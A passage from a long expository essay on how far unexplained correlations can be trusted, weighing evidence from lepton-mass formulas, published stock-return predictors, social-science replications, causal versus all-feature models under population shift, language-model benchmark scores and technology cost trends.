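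Gauss's conjecture had no adjustable parameters and passed more tests than any formula in physics is likely to, but none of those tests covered a different kind of case. Balmer's formula passed such tests when Lyman and Paschen found new families of spectral lines. Anyone checking primes one by one, however, could only reach numbers that were tiny relative to the scale of the problem.

### Cases nobody remembers

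The likelihood that Koide's success was luck depends partly on how many other formulas people tried. Suppose physicists in 1982 had proposed formulas whose predictions were spread evenly over the 20 MeV around the measured mass. About one in 100 would have landed within 0.1 MeV of today's value. Koide's success is striking if there were only five such formulas, but if there were several hundred, we should expect a few to do as well by luck, just as some unconnected genes pass a test when researchers search through thousands.

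Koide's formula has other rivals besides Barut's, though nobody has counted them. *Empirical Relationships among Lepton and Quark Masses* proposes one that gives the tau a mass of about 1,776.81. When that paper appeared, the measured value was 0.03 above its prediction and 0.13 below Koide's. Newer measurements have moved back towards Koide's prediction, but not far enough to rule out the rival. *Predicting the tauon mass* describes another formula, from 1992, that also fits. Impressive-looking matches are easy to find. As a warning, Rivero and Gsponer point out that one ratio they got by applying Koide's formula to all six quarks is very close to half of π.

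We can't estimate from historical cases how often unexplained patterns hold, because the well-known cases aren't typical. People remember Balmer because his formula was right, while most people who published a formula for a table of numbers and were wrong have dropped out of the textbooks. The well-known successes therefore probably make unexplained patterns look more reliable than they are. The well-known failures are unusual too. Pólya's conjecture is famous because it holds for more than 900 million numbers before it fails, whereas conjectures that are quickly refuted by a small number don't get named. This makes it look as if false patterns usually last much longer than they do.

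## How much of a published correlation remains in new data

Famous formulas are a biased selection, so a better way to find out how often patterns hold is to retest every pattern published in a field. The stock market suits this well. Since the 1970s, economists have published about 200 ways to predict which companies' shares will do better than others, and anyone with the price records can calculate how each would have performed after the original data ended. Only some of these economists explained their patterns, so we can also check whether the explained ones lasted better.

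### How economists test a predictor

Companies whose inventories have grown quickly tend to have lower share returns afterwards. Economists measure this with a hypothetical long-short portfolio, buying shares in the tenth of companies with the slowest inventory growth and selling short the tenth with the fastest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. The portfolio's return is the return on the shares bought minus the return on the shares sold, so a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out.

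A positive average return could be luck, so the economist divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance from one sample to another. The result is the t-statistic. The return on a typical portfolio of this kind varies by about 3.5 percentage points from month to month. Over 20 years, or 240 months, the average has a standard error of about 0.23 points (3.5 divided by the square root of 240). An average return of 0.5 per cent a month then has a t-statistic of about 2.2. If the true average were zero, the t-statistic would be above 2 or below −2 about 5 per cent of the time.

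Publishing only the results that pass this threshold makes even real patterns shrink in new data. Suppose a portfolio's true average return is exactly two standard errors. Chance will push its measured return above the threshold in half of all possible samples, and the measured return in those samples will average about 2.8 standard errors. In new data we should expect a return of 2 standard errors, which is 29 per cent less than the published figure, even though the market has not changed.

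### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), followed 97 predictors from 80 studies through three periods: the original sample, the gap between the end of the sample and publication (56 months on average), and the period after publication. The average long-short portfolio earned 0.58 per cent a month in the original sample. That return was 26 per cent lower in the gap and 58 per cent lower after publication.

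The gap is useful because few traders could have known about a predictor before its discoverers published it. McLean and Pontiff therefore take 26 per cent as an upper limit on the decline due to luck and selection in the original studies. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the pattern from the research. Traders who learn that some shares are too cheap will buy them, which raises the price and removes the extra return. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and returns fell less where the shares were risky or expensive to trade, which also fit this explanation.

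The estimates are rough, however. In a 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff put the decline at about 10 per cent before publication, which was not statistically different from zero, and 35 per cent after it. It is also hard to tell how much of the decline is due to traders exploiting the findings and how much to the original results being partly luck. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in how much predictors deteriorate, and that recent ones deteriorate more. Traders may have become quicker to exploit new research, but economists may also have searched harder and published more flukes.

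### Published predictors against a blind search

McLean and Pontiff had no comparison group of patterns that nobody had tried to explain. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, created one by searching company accounts with no theory about what they would find:

1. They took 241 items from companies' annual accounts, such as debt, inventories and income tax, and added the market value of each company's shares.
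2. They divided each of these 242 quantities by each of the 65 that were not zero for at least a quarter of companies in 1963. They also divided the change in each quantity by the earlier value of each of the 65. Removing duplicates left 29,315 ratios.
3. For each published predictor, they formed a long-short portfolio from every ratio over the same years that the original economists had used. They kept the ratios with a t-statistic above 2 in either direction, which were typically about 6,000.
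4. They rescaled all the portfolios to an average return of 1 per cent a month in those years, and then compared the published predictor with the average of the mined ones in the years that followed.

For example, if economists found a predictor in data from 1963 to 1990, the test used data from 1991 onward.

The two groups did almost equally well. In the March 2025 version of the paper, published predictors kept 52 per cent of their original return and mined ones kept 50 per cent. In the latest revision, of December 2025, both still kept about half. In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a commentary on that revision, the trader Varma gives the exact figures as 56 per cent for published predictors and 50 or 51 for mined ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Varma adds that the mined predictors do better than the published ones after an adjustment for some well-known sources of return.

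The comparison would be unfair if the mined predictors had started with much stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated it using only mined predictors whose t-statistics were within 10 per cent of the published predictor's and whose returns were within 30 per cent, and got similar results. One of the most famous published predictors is the ratio of a company's value in its own accounts to its value on the stock market. After 1990 it earned 0.61 per cent a month, while 163 mined predictors with a similar record up to then earned an average of 0.65 per cent. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing so, earned 0.72 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for its 44 mined counterparts.

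The blind search did well, even though searching through thousands of genes had produced many chance matches. Luck alone should have let through about 5 per cent of the ratios, or fewer than 1,500, but about 6,000 passed. Many of the ratios overlap, so the number that passed by luck could be some way from 1,500, but the surplus suggests that a large share of the candidates were real. That share affects how well a search does more than the number of candidates does.

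A search using stock ticker symbols, such as AAPL for Apple, supports the same point. Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 long-short portfolios from the first three letters of these symbols, for example by buying every company whose symbol starts with A and selling every company whose symbol starts with B. About 150 of these portfolios should pass the threshold by luck. The ones that did pass earned roughly nothing afterwards, even though this search was only about a ninth the size of the other.

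This fits Cabrera's requirement that a connection should be plausible before we use a correlation for prediction. Anyone could have judged that a company's accounts are relevant to the value of its shares and that the letters of its ticker code are not, without knowing which ratios would work or why. That judgement was enough to separate the correlations that kept half of their return from those that kept none, and detailed explanations added very little to it.

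The search could also have found patterns long before economists published them. Chen and colleagues ranked accounting items by their t-statistics between 1963 and 1980. All of the top 20 belonged to themes in the published research, including inventory growth, which economists did not publish as a predictor until 2002. The returns from these items did not shrink on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were typically 20 to 50 per cent of their original size.

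### Did the explanations help?

Economists have mostly explained predictors by risk or by mispricing. In a risk explanation, some shares earn more because their owners bear a risk that other people will pay to avoid. For example, companies that own a lot of real estate may suffer more in bad times. In a mispricing explanation, investors make mistakes, such as paying too little attention when a company announces that it will buy back its own shares. Some economists offered neither explanation. One wrote in a 1981 paper on the high returns of small companies that "it is not at all clear why it exists".

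If explanations help, risk explanations should help the most. Publicity doesn't make a risk go away, so investors should go on demanding a higher return for bearing it, whereas they can stop making a mistake once they hear about it. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and sorted the predictors by the explanation they found there. Their March 2025 version gives these estimates:

| Explanation in the original paper | Number of predictors | Share of the return that remained |
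|---|---|---|
| Risk | 34 | 34% |
| Mispricing | 105 | 54% |
| Neither, or no choice between them | 34 | 67% |

The order is the reverse of what the theory suggests. But the 33-point gap between the top and bottom rows has a standard error of 17 points, so it is only borderline statistically significant. The fall in the top row's returns is much clearer, and it should not have happened if the explanations were right.

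Predictors supported by mathematical models did no better. Only 24 of the 173 predictors had such a model, and the more rigorous the model, the less of the return remained. This trend could easily be due to chance, because only six predictors had models of the most rigorous type. For the real estate predictor, an economist had built an elaborate model of the whole economy that matched many features of the American data, but the predictor earned 0.08 per cent a month between 2005 and 2023.

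Chen and colleagues' results for risk-based predictors changed between versions of their paper. In an early version, *Peer-reviewed theory does not help predict the cross-section of stock returns* (March 2023), risk-based predictors lost 65 per cent of their return after publication and the others lost 50. *Does peer-reviewed theory help predict the cross-section of stock returns?* (November 2023) put the loss at about 50 per cent for every group, including the mined predictors. In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues say that predictors with risk explanations or formal models do about as well as mined ones, and that only research agnostic about the explanation shows signs of doing better. They no longer say that risk-based predictors do worse. Varma puts the advantage of agnostic research at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure.

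Varma reads too much into that advantage in concluding that the patterns that last are precisely the ones that resist explanation. An economist who declines to choose between risk and mispricing has not shown that a pattern resists explanation. Many of the agnostic predictors also use past share prices, which the blind search left out, so they may have lasted better because of the data they used. Stronger original evidence doesn't seem to be the reason, since they still did somewhat better than mined predictors with similar t-statistics and returns.

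### Explanations that experts offer and explanations that are true

Chen and colleagues sorted predictors by the explanations economists had given for them, and those explanations may have been wrong. Either the risk explanations were often wrong or the risks themselves faded. Chen and colleagues suspect that journals have been labelling mispricing as risk. They cite surveys of finance professionals, millionaires and finance professors, which found that the risks that matter in the journals were unimportant to people's actual investment decisions. So the study is good evidence that an expert's explanation in this field is no reason to trust a predictor more. We can't learn from it how predictors with true explanations would have done, because nobody has a list of them.

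A true explanation could be a reason to expect a return to disappear. Someone who knew that a return came from investors' mistakes should have expected it to last only until enough traders noticed, just as Bhogal's viewer expects the film to stop after five minutes. But the explanation is less useful than knowing when the film will end, because it can't be used to predict how long traders will take. If the mispricing predictors faded because traders noticed them, the explanations were right, and the patterns ended when the explanations stopped applying. Governments have a similar problem when a policy changes the behaviour that produced a pattern.

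It is still unclear how much of the decline was due to traders reading journals. The mined predictors also lost about half their return, though most had never appeared in a journal. Traders may have found these patterns for themselves, or fast internet connections may have made the whole market more efficient. Chen and colleagues split each published predictor's record at the end of its original sample, at the end of 2004 (when fast internet had become widespread), and at whatever date fitted the data best. With all three methods, returns fell by half or more around the early 2000s, so the researchers could not tell which cause was responsible. This makes it less certain that McLean and Pontiff's 32 points were an effect of publication, although the extra trading they observed still suggests that some traders were reading the research.

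### Replications in the social sciences

Follow-up studies in the social sciences are a cleaner test of how much of a published correlation was luck, because there, as in most fields, nobody makes money by removing a pattern. If a psychologist finds a correlation between two attitudes, for example, people will not usually change their attitudes because of it.

The largest recent replication study is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026). It belongs to SCORE, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA set up. The researchers started with 3,900 papers that 54 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology, and picked 1,500 as candidates for replication. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. They used the original materials where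 they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans beforehand. Some teams collected new data, while others found existing data that the original authors had not used. The median sample size was 545 in the replications, compared with 206 in the original studies.

About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. Another 40 per cent showed no clear effect, and 10 per cent showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. An earlier project that repeated 100 psychology studies matched the original results 39 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of success and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent, depending on the definition.

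The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so this share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. A typical published correlation would have been almost useless for making predictions in new data, even if it was real.

We can estimate how much of this shrinkage comes from selecting significant results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and researchers study 206 people. Their result will be significant if the correlation they measure is at least about 0.14, which will happen roughly 30 per cent of the time. These significant correlations will average about 0.18. For a study of this size, selection alone would therefore account for about half of the gap between 0.10 and 0.25. The rest may come from choices in the analysis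 that favoured a positive result, from original effects that didn't exist, or from differences between the two studies.

A replication can fail even when the original pattern is real. Tyner and colleagues chose samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. But if the true correlation is only 0.10, a replication with 545 people will miss it about a third of the time. Some of the 40 per cent with no clear effect are probably real patterns that are much weaker than first reported.

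The successes are harder to interpret because the teams kept conditions as close to those of the original studies as they could. Such replications test whether a pattern arose by chance, but they test the scope of the explanation only where conditions happened to differ. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 study of American voters that used Barack Obama as its example of a president. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of another country, and each choice assumes something about what produced the original result. If a replication with the current president failed, the original result might have been luck, or it might have been true only of Obama. Replication also can't expose an artefact that both studies share, such as a questionnaire that doesn't distinguish shyness from anxiety.

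### Guessing which findings will hold

Tyner and colleagues did not sort claims by how well they could be explained, so the social sciences have no direct counterpart to the comparison of risk, mispricing and agnostic predictors. The nearest evidence comes from studies that ask people to forecast which findings will replicate. If people can do this by judging how plausible a claim is, then background knowledge helps predict replication.

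Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, report forecasts for 3,000 papers by two methods. In one, participants traded in a market whose prices served as predictions. In the other, small groups discussed each paper and the researchers combined their estimates. When the researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications, the market was right 73 per cent of the time and the groups 68 per cent. With so few replications, either figure could be off by about 15 points, so the difference is no real evidence that one method was better.

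These forecasts are better than chance, but judgments of plausibility may not be the reason, because anyone who reads a paper can also see its sample size and how narrowly its result passed the significance threshold. An earlier experiment with laypeople better separates the two influences. Participants who read only short descriptions of 27 studies predicted the outcomes correctly 59 per cent of the time. When they also learned how strong the statistical evidence was, they were correct 67 per cent of the time. The statistical evidence therefore improved their predictions about as much as their sense of plausibility had, and both gains were small.

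Expertise has not made an obvious difference either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared how well beginners and more experienced judges predicted which claims from research done quickly during a crisis would replicate. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Experience may still give a modest advantage, but the advantage should have been easier to see if knowing a field's theories were a powerful guide to which findings would hold.

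*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers classic studies of social psychology and decision making. The markets again predicted the results only to some extent, and the researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

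## Experiments that move predictive models to new populations

The teams that repeated social science studies kept conditions close to the original ones, so we learn little from them about whether a pattern holds in a very different setting. Machine-learning researchers test this directly. They train a model on one population to predict an outcome from other facts about each person, called "features", and then check how well it predicts that outcome in another population. They can also train a second model on only the features that cause the outcome, to find out whether relying on explained patterns makes predictions more reliable.

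### Why causes should transfer best

Suppose 80 per cent of patients with a poor diet are anaemic, compared with 20 per cent of those with a good diet, and that diet causes the difference. One hospital puts 95 per cent of its anaemic patients in the east wing and 95 per cent of its other patients in the west wing. A model that goes by diet guesses correctly for 80 per cent of patients. A model that goes by the wing guesses correctly for 95 per cent, and adding diet to it would not help. Now we move both models to other hospitals, where diet has the same effect:

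| How the hospital uses its wings | Diet model | Wing model |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first hospital | 80% | 95% |
| The same way, with more exceptions | 80% | 88% |
| At random | 80% | 50% |
| The other way round | 80% | 5% |

The wing model is still the better one in the second hospital, but it is useless in the third and nearly always wrong in the fourth. If we know nothing about how the next hospital uses its wings and want to limit how wrong our predictions could be, we should predict from diet.

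Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the general version for models that predict an outcome Y from a weighted sum of features X. We want the weights b that make the worst average squared error, over all possible populations e, as small as it can be:

minimise over b: max over e of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

The populations can differ in any way, provided the change does not act directly on the outcome or alter how the outcome depends on its causes. The best weights are then the causal ones, which give each direct cause its true effect and every other feature zero. The only error they leave is the random variation in the outcome, which is the same in every population. Any other weights can produce arbitrarily large error in a population with extreme enough feature values.

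*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Meinshausen with proving that the causal predictor is the only one with this property if the causal relationship is linear and every variable except the outcome can shift without limit. The argument also assumes we have measured all the direct causes.

### A test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), put the idea to a large test. They took 16 yes-or-no questions from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and split the data for each into a population for training and a different one for testing. Six of the tasks give an idea of the range:

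| Question | Trained on | Moved to | Causal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this worker earn at least $56,000? | The US outside New England | New England | 4 of 23 |
| Is this person unemployed? | People who finished high school | People who did not | 11 of 26 |
| Did this person vote for president? | The US outside the South | The South | 8 of 54 |
| Does this person have high blood pressure? | People of low or normal weight | Overweight people | 5 of 18 |
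| Will this intensive-care patient die in hospital? | Patients with other insurance or none | Patients on Medicare | 5 of 7,491 |
| Does this person have diabetes? | White people | People of other races | 4 of 25 |

Before training anything, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
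- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

Some features, such as the year of a survey, fit none of these groups.

They then trained 42,000 models with up to 23 different methods and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the original population and the new one, though in some tasks their lead was within the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everybody.

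In seven tasks, the models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy in the move than the causal models did. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, and they did so by giving the most common answer. These results count against one possible defence of causal models, which is that they start from a lower accuracy but lose less of it in the move.

Software that searches for causes did not help either. Several such algorithms usually found no causes. One reversed cause and effect and listed the number of weeks people had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment.

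Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task to see whether any would outperform the full set. Some did in only one task, which was to predict whether a student would solve a problem in an online learning tool. All of those subsets left out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, so this exception, which nobody has explained, doesn't support the view that models relying on causes transfer better to new populations.

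### The diabetes task

The diabetes data come from a telephone health survey of about 1.4 million Americans. The four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity, diet, exercise and income are only arguably causal because diabetes can change them. Insulin treatment, for example, can make people gain weight. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and past strokes, all of which diabetes makes more likely.

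The link from an outcome to its effects can be as stable across populations as the link from its causes to the outcome. If we know only that a respondent is a married woman with a degree who used to smoke, we can hardly guess whether she has diabetes. Her weight and blood pressure would help much more, and they would probably help whatever her race, because diabetes damages blood vessels in everyone. Doctors diagnose most diseases from symptoms, which are effects of the disease, and they can still do so when a patient comes from somewhere else.

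However, effects of the predicted outcome were a poor guide by themselves. In the five tasks for which Nastl and Hardt had these anti-causal features, models that used only them did no better in the original population than giving everybody the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. But adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks.

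The direction of the diabetes result is more impressive than its size. The models were right for about 87 or 88 per cent of White respondents and about 83 per cent of the others. Most of this drop arises because diabetes is more common among the other respondents, whatever features a model uses. Even a model that always answers "no" is 4.7 percentage points less accurate for them. Within each group, accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point between sets of features.

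### Why the theory survives

Nastl and Hardt are right that their results don't contradict the theory. The theory is a piece of mathematics, and they tested whether its assumptions hold in data like these.

One assumption is that the model's features include all the causes. The 25 diabetes features include neither age nor family history, two of the main risk factors. High blood pressure and strokes are more common in older people, so they can partly stand in for age in a model that includes them, but not in one that uses only education, sex, marital status and smoking.

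The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and New England and the South were not chosen to be the worst case for a model. In the hospital example, the wing model does better as long as more than 80 per cent of patients are in the wing we would expect. Nastl and Hardt simulated shifts of different sizes and similarly found that using all the features worked best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features. In that case, using only the causal features worked better.

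They also suggest a reason why using every feature might often be the right choice. Suppose the new population contains the same kinds of people as the old one, only in different proportions. If most obese people with high blood pressure and a past stroke have diabetes in one population, most such people have it in the other. The best guess for each kind of person is then the same in both populations, and a model with more features can tell the kinds apart better.

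Causal relationships can fail to transfer too. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Transfer requires the mechanism to stay the same, and here it did not, so even a true explanation of the improvement in Tennessee gave no reason to expect the same improvement in California.

Correlations can also reverse. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. Patients with asthma were at lower risk than the rest because the hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment was saving them. A doctor who relied on the pattern would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

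I don't think a rule of using only causal features would have been enough here, though people often use this case to argue for causal models. Having asthma did lower these patients' risk, by getting them better care, so anyone who kept asthma in the model as a cause would have made the same mistake. They would have needed to know how asthma lowered the risk to see that it would stop doing so at home.

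### Causes that nobody measured

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation of why extra features help. It attributes the benefit to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both how much a household earns and whether it gets food stamps. If policies differ between states, the relationship between income and food stamps will differ too, even though income is a cause of who gets them. Any feature that carries information about the policies can then improve the prediction, even if it has no effect on who gets food stamps.

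In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within every population, but a hidden factor lowered the outcome in populations where the feature was high. A model trained on the pooled data predicted that the outcome would fall as the feature rose, the opposite of the relationship within each population. Adding another feature that reflected the hidden factor improved the model's predictions for new populations.

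Reddy and colleagues also trained models on eight of the tasks that Nastl and Hardt had used. These are the average accuracies in the new populations:

| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
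| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Using all the features beat using only the causal ones by 3 to 7 points, but for three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did best. A model therefore performs much worse if we keep only the features that are certainly causes, but loses very little if we leave out only those with no plausible effect on the outcome. Similarly, in the stock market, predictors from company accounts did about as well without an expert's explanation as with one. The last three methods in the table are designed to cope with changes of population, but none did as well as ordinary decision trees.

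The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is indirect. Reddy and colleagues measured how the features, the outcomes and the relationships between them differed across populations. They found all the kinds of difference that hidden confounders would produce, but other things could produce them too, such as a real change in how a cause works. They also asked a language model to suggest what the confounders might be, which generated hypotheses but did not test them.

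### Cases where causal models did better

In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) give an example in which the causal model performs better. They simulated a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. In the simulation, smoking and diet cause cancer but lung volume does not. Lung volume is a common effect of other variables, and including it distorts the model's estimate of the effect of smoking. They trained one model on all three features and another on only smoking and diet, then applied both to a simulated clinical trial in which participants received financial support and treatment for their lung volume.

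The model with all three features did slightly better in the original setting, and the causal model did better in the trial, as the theory predicts. But Pichler and Hartig wrote the simulation, so they knew every cause and had data on all the direct ones they needed. They also chose a trial that disrupted the correlations the larger model relied on. A researcher about to run an experiment may be in a similar position, because an experiment deliberately breaks the usual correlations between variables.

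Results from real hospitals are more mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on patients aged 75 or under, using only direct causes. The model predicted well for older patients, but a version with all the variables did even better.

A compromise may work better than a strict choice of features. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents. Its models could use both causal and non-causal features, but were penalised for average errors that differed from one database to another. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure should have much the same effect on it everywhere. But doctors give them to the sickest patients, so the drugs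 are also associated with death, and the strength of that association depends on each hospital's prescribing habits. The penalty discourages reliance on associations that vary in this way.

The penalty improved predictions in new hospitals, mainly in those that differed most from the training data. One of the databases that Londschien and colleagues expected to be most unusual came from a Chinese children's hospital. These results are some evidence from real patients that causal thinking helps when the shift is large, as the theory predicts.

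They also examined how useful the outside data were once the new hospital had data of its own. With very few local patients, using the outside model unchanged worked best. With more, adjusting that model to the local data worked best, and with enough local patients the outside data added nothing. In earlier work on these records, quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data.

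### Patterns among the models' scores

Researchers have also found regularities in the models' accuracy. When they plot many models' accuracy on data like the training data against their accuracy on data from a different distribution, the points often fall close to a straight line. They can then estimate a new model's accuracy on the new distribution from its accuracy on data like the training data, without knowing how the model works.

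*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an extension by Baek and colleagues, who found that when the line holds for accuracy, it also holds for how often two neural networks agree. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the right answers, so they can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data.

The line has known exceptions. One arises when the training data contain a misleading correlate, like the hospital wing. The points then form a crescent, and estimates from agreement no longer match the true accuracies. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports another exception, using pictures of handwritten digits whose colours usually matched the digit. Colour was a less reliable clue in the test pictures. The line held when all the training labels were correct, but it broke down when some were wrong and the models had memorised them. It still held if the researchers stopped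 training before the models did so.

A similar regularity links the scores of AI language models on different benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. The first is a rough measure of general ability, and models with more of it do better on nearly every benchmark. The second reflects whether a model is relatively better at some kinds of task, such as coding, or at others, such as competition mathematics.

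To test whether this pattern holds for new models, they took 27 that came out in 2025 and predicted each one's scores using only data on models released before it. They revealed a few of the new model's own scores at random and predicted the rest:

| Scores revealed | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If ten of a model's 30 published scores are revealed, ten of the 30 errors are zero, and the median falls between the fifth and sixth smallest errors of the 20 actual predictions. About three quarters of those predictions could then be further off than the median. With only one score revealed, this hardly matters.

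An error of 5 points is still quite good for this kind of data. A model's score on one benchmark can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 when different testers use different software. In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, and their predictions put two models in the right order 92 per cent of the time when the true scores were at least 5 points apart.

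The pattern covers only the kinds of benchmark that people publish scores for. It might not hold for a new kind of test, and forecasting how a model will misbehave in real use is a different problem.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also compared their method with GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. When they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, its median error was 4.70 points, about the same as the 4.63 they got from the numerical pattern alone. When they included the names, the error fell to 3.50. The names may have helped by indicating what a benchmark tests, but GPT-5.5 may also have memorized some of the published scores.

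## Extrapolating trends over time

Nastl and Hardt could check their models because the people in the new populations had already answered the surveys. Someone who projects a trend into the future has no such data. The next patient in a clinic may well eat much as earlier patients did, but next year is always later than every year in the record. Every forecast therefore goes beyond the observed range, like a suction pump built taller than any tried before.

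A trend also happens only once. Researchers can examine another 500 carriers of a gene, but the price of solar panels has only one history, and nobody can draw a random sample of years that includes future ones. As the next best option, researchers can collect many trends and forecast each one from many past dates, using only the figures available by then.

### Forecasting costs from past dates

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated trends in the costs of technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They started from Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Its general form is that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. The Titius–Bode rule also relied on a roughly constant ratio between the distances of successive planets from the Sun, and it correctly predicted the distance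 of Uranus but not of Neptune.

They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. When the cost falls by a constant percentage each year, y falls by a constant amount.

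The usual method had been to fit a straight line to the logarithms of prices, which treats shocks differently from a random walk. If a shortage doubles the price of a panel, someone who has fitted a line expects the price to return to the line. Someone using the random walk expects the price to resume its fall from the doubled level.

The test had four steps:

1. Pick a technology and a past year, and take the six most recent yearly costs, which give five yearly changes.
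2. Average the five changes in the logarithm. The steps in between cancel out, so this is just the last value minus the first, divided by five.
3. Project that average change up to 20 years ahead.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened.

Repeating this for every possible year produced 6,391 forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors should be if the model is right. If m is the number of past changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is:

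(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. We would face these even if we knew the true drift. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year we project it. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same short record. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of the usual yearly shock:

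| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

A short record adds little error to a forecast for next year but more than doubles the error of a forecast for 20 years ahead.

The real errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, probably because shocks carry over, so one unusually good year for costs tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond represented this with one number, the same for every technology. They chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors fit well at nearly all 20 horizons, so the match in overall size proves little. A more direct estimate from the individual technologies gave 0.25, which fitted clearly worse. But no single number could have matched the growth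 in the errors over 20 years if they had been growing in some other way.

Longer records also improved the forecasts about as much as they would if the trends were stable. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not frequent or large enough to ruin the forecasts. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast.

The choice of technologies probably makes the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The test could therefore have left out a technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, even though a forecaster who extrapolated from the first ten years would have been wrong. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost generally rose.

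Farmer and Lafond made these forecasts without using any information about why a cost was falling. The nuclear experts, who presumably knew a lot about what drove costs, underestimated American costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond established that someone who can't explain a trend can often still know how wrong a forecast of it is likely to be.

### Solar panels in 2030

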